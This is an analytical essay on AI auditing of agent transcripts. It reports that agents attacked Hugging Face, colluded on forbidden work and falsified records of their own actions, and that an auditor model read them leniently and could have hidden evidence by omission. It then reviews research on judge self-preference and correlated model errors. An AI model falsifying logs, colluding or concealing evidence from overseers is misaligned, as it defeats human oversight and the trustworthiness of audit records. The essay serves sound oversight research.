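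It is not clear why GPT-5.6 Sol was so lenient. It may have favoured a model from its own family, a tendency that other researchers have measured directly. Or perhaps any language model that reads a long series of one agent's justifications starts to accept them. An auditor from another developer would help in the first case but not the second. The investigation does not show which explanation is right, because it reports no comparison with another developer's model on the same transcripts.

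### If the auditor had lied

METR also says its methods offered no reliable protection against deliberate deception by the analysis agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had worked with other agents on things it knew were off limits, and reading transcripts full of such cooperation might have made it more likely to think of colluding. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident they would have.

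An invented event can contradict the raw data, but a deceptive auditor would not have to invent one. It could leave an entry off its list, or give it a 2 for importance when it deserved a 5. The next agent to read the list would usually be another copy of the same model.

Reading transcripts at random is a poor safeguard when the hidden evidence is rare. If the auditor had concealed something in five of the 1,300 transcripts, investigators who read 20 random ones in full would have had only about a 7% chance of picking any of the five. At a million tokens each, those 20 transcripts would also have taken about 1,000 hours to read.

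Some evidence points against a cover-up. The analysis agents reported a great deal of incriminating material, including many of the falsified records, and one of them was the first to flag the malicious pull request. A model trying to protect the attackers in general would have had reason to hide this material. This is weaker evidence against a few selective omissions, but the known failures look like ordinary error and excessive sympathy, which don't require an intention to deceive.

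### Records that the agents could alter

Even an honest and careful auditor depends on accurate transcripts. In at least 96 of these transcripts, or over 7%, an agent had successfully falsified entries in the record of its own actions. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, easy-to-spot tests like this one. Where the agents explained their interest in tampering, they wanted to fool an imagined automated scorer, not people. They also showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which often made their intentions obvious.

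An auditor that sees only records can detect a forgery if the records contain some sign of it, such as an output that contradicts the command or reasoning that mentions the forgery. If an agent produced a consistent false record and never mentioned doing so, the auditor would have nothing to notice. A more capable auditor, or one from another developer, would not help, because it would read the same false entries.

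METR doubts that the agents managed to tamper in a way that hid itself. That would be a large step up from crude tests, and the investigators would have expected to see some attempts in between. The argument is sensible, but the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to look for those attempts, and it had already missed some of the crude tests.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had provided. They could both be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different set of logs, but neither organization explains the discrepancy in its report. The discrepancy matters because the best protection against forged records is a second copy that the agents cannot reach.

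The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator control over the system that stored the board. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have changed the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out. System resets had also wiped parts of some transcripts, and others ended early, so the investigators had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

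### Would another developer's model have helped?

Despite these problems, METR says that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. The realistic alternatives were a much narrower investigation or a different AI auditor.

Hugging Face had already used a model from a different developer, without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead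 of the usual days.

This is good evidence that a model from another developer can do part of the job. However, the staff mainly wanted a timeline, a list of the credentials involved and an assessment of the real damage. The log they worked from recorded the attackers' actions but not their private reasoning, so GLM-5.2 was exposed to far less self-justification. We therefore can't infer from its success whether it would have described the malicious pull request more candidly.

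If OpenAI's investigators had used another developer's model, the auditor would at least not have been examining copies of itself. If the summaries were charitable because the auditor favoured its own model family, an outside model's summaries should have been more accurate. A second opinion on the pull request would also have been more useful from a model with different training. The investigators could have checked without repeating the whole audit, by having a second model reread 100 random transcripts. That would have cost about $30,000 if the second model used credits at the same rate as the first.

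However, an auditor from another model family might have misread messages that GPT-5.6 Sol understood. The agents wrote to each other in a compressed shorthand, and METR noticed that they often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Sol may have had some of the same advantage as an auditor.

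The investigators also ran into safeguards like those that had stopped Hugging Face. OpenAI's filters interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company gave them access without the filters. To use a competitor's hosted model, they would have needed similar access from the competitor and OpenAI's permission to send it confidential transcripts. Running an open model such as GLM-5.2 on OpenAI's machines could have avoided both problems, but the investigators would still have had to check whether it was good enough for the work.

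## Do AI auditors favour systems from their own developer?

GPT-5.6 Sol's charitable summaries of other OpenAI agents could have been own-family favouritism. Researchers have looked for this tendency in other settings, but they have used similar names for different biases. A judge may prefer wording similar to its own. It may judge an action more leniently because the conversation makes the action look like its own. It may also favour models from its own family or company, however their output is worded. An overseer can address some of these biases without switching to an auditor from another developer.

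Models' preference for their own text has been studied the longest. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and linked this ability to its preference for them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gave a simpler explanation: judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is the most predictable to it.

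### The same action, apparently by a different author

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept an action's wording the same and changed only who seemed to have written it. A chat consists of the user's messages and the assistant's, and the model treats the assistant's messages as its own. In the baseline, the model rated an action shown in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared in the assistant's last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

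The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models fixed software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct. The researchers checked the fixes by running the software's tests. The models also rated the security of code they had written under the influence of malicious comments planted in the files. Other tasks involved phishing emails, fake system warnings and leaks of confidential documents.

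When GPT-5 rated its own bug fixes in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn version and 89% in the same-turn version, because the ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working fixes. In one of the security tests, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed the malicious comment. Some ratings reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own doing. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

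Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. The bias was much weaker when the action really came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 99% when GPT-5's fixes appeared in the conversation as Claude's own. A developer that tests its monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions could therefore conclude that the monitor is reliable, then find that it does worse at judging its own actions.

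The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This doesn't require a second model or a second developer, though it costs more than a follow-up question in the same conversation. Self-attribution probably doesn't explain the leniency METR found, because METR's analysis agents were separate from the attackers and read the attackers' transcripts as evidence. However, the self-attribution experiments covered short exchanges and did not test how a model judges a very long transcript.

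### Favouring a relative or an employer

A new conversation won't help if the judge favours all the models in its family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) estimated self-bias and family bias separately in *Play Favorites*, adjusting for the quality of the answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Some judges also overrated other models in their family, but Llama and Mistral models did not. These effects were small, but so are the differences between leading models. The self-bias was about as large as the 0.02 gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

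No judge in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) scored its own output, so any favouritism had to be toward related models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reviews this and similar studies and puts the advantage for related models at roughly 3 to 12 points. The judges in *CAREBench* (2026) made a safety judgement, deciding whether a model's response to a situation involving risk to a child was acceptable. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. This did not substantially change how the models compared with each other.

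A model might also favour its developer as a company. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions whose answers shouldn't depend on which company is named. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

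In another test, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer from a different company, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper often used to argue that people can make a dull job more interesting. It did so in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

The models usually didn't disclose the bias. In the job test, most of them mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time, in either their answers or their reasoning summaries. Claude Fable 5's reasoning summaries, however, mentioned a conflict of interest 57.6% of the time when Anthropic was making the offer. When asked about an AI bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had changed their estimate. An overseer who looks for favouritism in an auditor's written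 reasoning could easily miss it.

Betley and colleagues also had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file randomly labelled them as coming from two Claude models and two GPT models. An unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions, but treated the two labels equally on proofs. Neither agent ever told the user that labels had influenced its choices. On the general questions, the bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the columns containing questions and answers.

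Labels mattered more here than in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, perhaps because the agents had to choose between answers of similar quality, so even a slight preference could decide the result. An audit that ranks several developers' models may therefore be more vulnerable to favouritism than one that looks for sabotage in a single transcript. The results don't show which company's models are the most biased, because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude.

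### When the higher score is deserved

A judge that gives models from its own family higher scores may be right. Strong models tend to write good answers, and a fair judge should score those answers highly even when they come from its own family. According to Żatuchin's review, most of the self-preference that strong judges show on tasks with checkable answers is deserved.

One way to separate favouritism from merit is to have judges from different developers score the same material. Here is an invented example in which two companies, A and B, each use their own judge on both companies' agents:

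| | Share of A's agents flagged | Share of B's agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A's judge | 4% | 10% |
| B's judge | 6% | 12% |

A's judge flags B's agents more than twice as often as A's, probably because A's agents behave better and the judge is a little more lenient with everyone. B's judge finds the same difference of six percentage points, so the ratio alone doesn't show that A's judge is biased. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) warns that a generally lenient judge will seem to favour related models if nobody checks how it treats others.

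If B's judge had instead flagged 8% of A's agents and 10% of B's, the two judges' estimates of the difference would be four percentage points apart. That would be evidence of favouritism, but it wouldn't show whether A's judge was too lenient with A's agents or B's judge was too harsh on them. The companies would need people or a third developer's judge to find out.

Researchers make this comparison in several ways. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compares a judge's score for a related model's answer with the average score from outside judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use trusted verdicts to measure the answer's real quality. According to Żatuchin, they also found that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so familiar wording explains a good part of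 the bias.

A judge that can't answer a question may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, not because it favours its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by comparing how a judge votes when one answer is its own with how it votes when both come from other models. Only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant after this correction, but they made up about 90% of the total effect, so the correction mostly removed weak cases.

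### Studies that find little favouritism

Some studies find no consistent family effect. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was biased against smaller Qwen models by 2.8 points. The family effect in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) was slightly negative and not significant, even though five of the six judges favoured their own text. *CoEval* (2026) reports small effects that changed sign between medical and legal tasks.

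*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that a judge gained no advantage from being in the same model family as the model whose output it judged. Judges had to pick the one true description of a conversation from a list written by Qwen2.5-7B. When given the transcript, the larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.988 out of 1, against 0.999 for a DeepSeek model. In a harder version, the judges read a translation of a model's activations instead of the transcript, and even Qwen2.5-7B itself did no better than the DeepSeek model.

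This is weak evidence against favouritism because Qwen2.5-7B wrote both the true and the false descriptions, so a judge's bias towards Qwen's writing would have done little to favour the true ones.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare chatbot answers on 40 traits, such as politeness and confidence. They measured how the scores changed when they swapped the judges, and used GPT models, which are unrelated to either judge, as a neutral comparison. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average effect of the judge and the judged model coming from the same family was only 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude.

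The averages were small partly because positive and negative effects cancelled out. On one trait, giving conclusions without full reasoning, the effect for Gemini reached 0.54. The researchers can't tell whether Gemini was favouring its family or just understood that trait differently from Claude. Either would be a problem for an overseer, because tools such as Petri score transcripts on individual qualities, and a judge with no bias on average could still give very inaccurate scores for deception.

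### Does an outside auditor correct a judge better?

Even an unbiased auditor from another developer is useful only if it corrects mistakes that one from the same developer would miss. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, using multiple-choice questions that each contained a misleading cue. The cue was an irrelevant remark, the user's own opinion, or a claim that most people or leading experts chose a certain answer. One model answered, and a second, the auditor, read its reasoning and gave the final answer. The researchers did not warn the auditor about the cue.

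The table shows the share of final answers that were correct, and each figure is based on 200 questions. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Who gave the final answer | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, with no audit | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, auditing Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.725 | 0.807 |
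| GPT-4o, auditing Qwen2.5-72B | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 | 0.824 |
| GLM-5, auditing Qwen2.5-72B | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.778 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, auditing Qwen2.5-72B | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.905 | 0.825 | 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3, auditing Qwen2.5-72B | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| Kimi-K2.5, auditing Qwen2.5-72B | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.715 | 0.605 |

When the audited model faced false appeals to expert authority, an auditor from the same model family raised accuracy only from 0.665 to 0.740, while GPT-4o as auditor raised it to 0.828. GPT-4o beat the same-family auditor on three of the four biases. On the fourth, deference to the user's opinion, GPT-4o did slightly worse than no audit, and GLM-5 was by far the best auditor.

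Wang and colleagues conclude that the auditor should be a different model from the judge, but their results give only limited support for choosing one from a different family. On average, the same-family pair did better than the pairs with four of the five outside auditors. Using Kimi-K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3 as the auditor gave much worse results than having no audit, although Kimi-K2.5 had resisted three of the four cues better than any other model when it answered alone.

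The comparison is also uneven because the same-family auditor was checking a smaller model's work. When working alone, GPT-4o was already better than Qwen2.5-72B at resisting appeals to authority, scoring 0.780 against 0.665. That difference is large enough to explain GPT-4o's whole lead as an auditor on that bias.

The researchers got the best results by matching the auditor to the bias. They used GLM-5 where the user had given an opinion and GPT-4o everywhere else. This raised accuracy on a separate set of questions to 0.884, compared with 0.824 for GPT-4o alone, but it requires knowing in advance which bias to expect. The better auditor also depended on the task. When the models judged which of two responses people preferred, GPT-4o corrected deference to the user better than GLM-5 did.

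### How much a different developer removes

Using an auditor from a different developer should remove most of the bias that comes from a model preferring its own text, and any bias towards the company that built the auditee. Some bias may remain if the two models are linked through training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. So if company B trains its model partly on output from company A's model, A's model may still audit B's too leniently. Other work suggests that judges favour models that behave like the judge, regardless of who developed them.

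Language models also seem to prefer AI-written text in general. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models from four developers chose between product descriptions written by a person and by a model. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Across products, research abstracts and film summaries, a model's extra preference for its own text was only about 2 percentage points, and could have been zero. These models are old, and Żatuchin discloses a business interest in the question. But if newer models have the same preference, an agent's fluent excuses could appeal to an auditor from another developer almost as much as to one from its own.

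The likely benefit of a different developer is therefore modest. Suppose an auditor would catch 80 of 100 bad transcripts if it had no bias. If a family advantage of 3 to 12 points translated directly into missed cases, which these studies don't establish, it would catch 68 to 77. An equally capable auditor from another developer, without that bias, would catch 80, but one that could catch only 65 would make the audit worse. Hiding the auditee's name and starting a new conversation are easy and don't risk using a weaker auditor, so it makes sense to do both before looking for another developer's model.

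## Do systems from different developers make different mistakes?

Even an auditor with no favouritism can share a blind spot with the system it audits. Using a different developer's model helps only if the two companies' models tend to make different mistakes. Software engineers faced a similar problem decades before language models, when they hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail on different inputs.

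### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program to the same specification. All the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says cost was a major obstacle because N versions cost about N times as much as one. People have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

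If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

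Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Checking the Virginia program against the Irvine one would have caught the Virginia program's failures only where the two gave different wrong results.

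Some of the shared failures came from misunderstandings a competent person could easily have. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson studied short programs written by students, and warned that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless.

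### Hard cases and different methods

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how two programs can fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest, even if the programmers had no contact and shared no code. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so both programs' failures cluster on those inputs. This can happen even when the programs fail independently on any particular input.

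The same can happen with auditors. Suppose that 80% of bad transcripts are easy and 20% are hard, and that an auditor misses 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Two such auditors would both miss 2% of the bad transcripts (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30²), even if they had nothing in common except the transcripts they read. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1%.

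*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this reasoning to programs developed by deliberately different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures become rarer, and can in theory be rarer than if the programs failed independently. Suppose bad transcripts are half reward hacking and half sandbagging. One auditor misses 15% of the reward hacking and 5% of the sandbagging, and the other does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, both auditors miss the same transcript only 0.75% of the time (15% × 5%), compared with 1% (10% × 10%) if their misses were independent overall.

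Separate development doesn't guarantee different methods. Two companies can independently train similar networks on similar text without trying to make their models fail in different places. To get the benefit that Littlewood and Miller describe, an overseer might do better to combine an auditor that reads transcripts with one that examines activations, even if the same company built both, than to combine two transcript readers from different companies.

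### From correlation to missed faults

Researchers usually summarise how far two systems err together with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always err together. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply this to audits. Suppose the auditee fails to notice a fault in its own work with probability p₁, and the auditor misses it with probability p₂. Then:

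chance that both miss it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both have the same miss rate p, this becomes:

chance that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two systems each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults are missed by both. That share rises to 4.6% if the correlation between their errors is 0.4, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing.

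Adding more auditors may not solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common causes from reliability engineering, where a common cause is one event or ingredient that makes several systems fail together. In their model, the auditee and its auditors share parts, such as the same underlying model or the same safety filters. With probability γ, a fault falls into a blind spot created by the shared parts, and all of the systems miss it. Otherwise each system misses it independently with probability q. If there are k systems, counting the auditee:

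chance that the fault escapes = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. Adding auditors that share the same parts therefore cannot lower the escape rate below γ, though a single auditor without those parts might.

Whether such a floor exists in practice is hard to tell from the usual data. Ghanem and Al-Bander take a correlation of about 0.44 from a study of AI judges and assume a miss rate of 10%. In their common-cause model, this gives a floor of about 4.6%. But they also show that a model with no common cause, in which faults simply vary in difficulty, fits the same two numbers and has no floor at all:

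| Systems that could catch the fault | Independent errors | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | almost 0% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns are identical for up to two systems, so comparing systems in pairs can't distinguish varying difficulty from a common cause. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more auditors, because going from two systems to nine cuts the escape rate by about four fifths under varying difficulty but hardly changes it under a common cause.

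The highest floor consistent with the data is 4.6%. At that level, common causes would account for almost half of each system's misses. The engineering standard IEC 61508 gives an expected share of 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems of diverse design. If the true floor is lower than 4.6%, the share of misses from common causes is lower too.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an auditor from another vendor would catch 51% of the faults that the auditee missed, compared with 10% for an auditor from the same family. This gap depends on their assumption that common causes produce 90% of a same-family auditor's misses, and it would be smaller if that share were lower.

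### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared errors in more than 350 models, mainly using two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce 33% agreement. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covers 349 models, pairs agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

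The researchers also estimated how much of this agreement is associated with having the same developer. On Helm, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only about 2 percentage points, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it added about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added another 8. Accuracy mattered more than a shared developer on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised the agreement rate by more than 5 points. Two accurate models from different companies may therefore share more of their errors than two mediocre models from the same company.

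Models from different developers can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong (about 22% of all the questions). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

A third test was closer to auditing. Twenty models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of the scores with human ratings. Errors correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. Sharing a company added only 0.02 to the correlation, which could be due to chance. The human ratings may account for part of the 0.65, because an unusually harsh or generous rating shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

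Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The measure, CAPA, removes this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

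Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers aren't treated as disagreeing completely.

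Goel and colleagues used this measure to study AI judges. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of that could be because good models resemble good judges and deserve high marks, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

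Shared errors can produce this favouritism even when the judge has no bias towards its own model family. A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct, whichever model that is. Choosing a judge from another developer removes the problem only to the extent that the two models make different errors.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results aren't fully independent. If the trend continues, using an auditor from a different developer will help less as models improve, though better models will also make fewer mistakes.

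### Nine judges with two votes

Some overseers use a panel of judges instead of a single auditor. The effective number of votes is how many fully independent judges would carry the same information as the panel:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this for nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the judges had to decide whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair.

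The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about one time in 11, so an overseer who treats agreement between several developers' models as near-proof would be overconfident.

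Only two of the 36 pairs of judges came from the same developer, so the average correlation of 0.391 is essentially a correlation between developers. Individual pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. If each judge missed 10% of faults, both judges in the least correlated pair would miss the same 2.4% of faults, compared with 6.4% for the most correlated pair. An overseer could therefore gain a lot by measuring the correlation between each candidate auditor and the auditee, rather than only checking that different companies built them.

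### The same model against another developer's

Few studies measure the gain from replacing a copy of the same model with a different model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared the two directly by running small models from four developers several times on two-choice questions about common misconceptions. The errors of two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for two different models. At these correlations, ten copies of one model would be worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2.

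Suppose, as an illustration, that these correlations applied to audits and that auditor and auditee each missed 10% of faults. The formula for joint misses then shows how many of the auditee's missed faults the auditor would catch:

| Auditor | Correlation | Auditor's miss rate | Share of the auditee's missed faults it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the auditee | 0.68 | 10% | 29% |
| Another developer's model | 0.40 | 10% | 54% |
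| Another developer's weaker model | 0.40 | 20% | 32% |
| Fully independent model | 0 | 10% | 90% |

An equally capable model from another developer would catch nearly twice as many of these faults as a copy. A model with double the miss rate would lose almost all of that advantage. Even the equally capable model would catch far fewer than the 90% an overseer would expect if they treated the two systems as independent.

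These numbers come from small models and from questions chosen because people often get them wrong. Models that learned from people's writing may share unusually many errors on such questions. The study also compares different models with copies of one model. If a company audits its newest model with an older one of its own, the overlap in their errors would probably be between those two cases.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a much higher correlation between the errors of models from different developers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 real events, such as political and economic developments, whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

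The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so all forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters independently choose random numbers centred on 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would correlate at about 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The human figures don't provide a fair baseline either, because they come from earlier research rather than these 568 questions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is more convincing evidence of a shared bias.

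### Are some questions just hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher expects. Kim and colleagues compared models with random guessers, and Goel and colleagues compared them with independent models of the same accuracy. Neither baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others, which is how Eckhardt and Lee explained shared failures among programs.

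Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses these to predict how often each model will be right. After they accounted for difficulty, the excess correlation on Helm shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models err independently, because the researchers had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models failed it. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will just look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models probably share much of their design and training, but they appeared almost unrelated until the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that any pattern of agreement is compatible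 with independent errors if questions can differ in enough ways.

They leave the Helm result undecided. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more varied models, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their skill at particular subjects. They conclude that difficulty can't explain all of the agreement. This is some evidence that a model's origin affects which mistakes it makes, though Kim and colleagues found that knowing only which company built a model predicts little.

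The other studies hold up differently against the objection:

- Kohli partly answers it by comparing questions on which people disagreed to a similar extent. When he shuffled each judge's errors among such questions, the average correlation was only 0.06, compared with the real 0.391. But a question can be easy for people and hard for models, and this test would count that as shared error.
- Begin and colleagues measured same-model and cross-model correlations on the same kind of questions. Difficulty probably raises both figures, so the gap between them is more reliable than either figure alone.
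- Spiro makes no adjustment for difficulty.

Questions that are easy for people but hard for models matter especially in an audit, because they correspond to faults that a careful person would have noticed but no AI system reports. Jo and colleagues' method would treat them as hard questions and remove them from the excess correlation.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that, in operation, it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. If both systems miss the same 4.6% of faults, the overseer misses them too, whether the cause is difficulty or a shared ingredient.

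The cause matters when choosing between a more capable auditor and one that learned from different data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically why retraining on the same data may not be enough. If a rare group of cases is missing from the data, every model trained on that data can fail on the group, regardless of the random choices made in training.

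### Wrong answers and wrong aims

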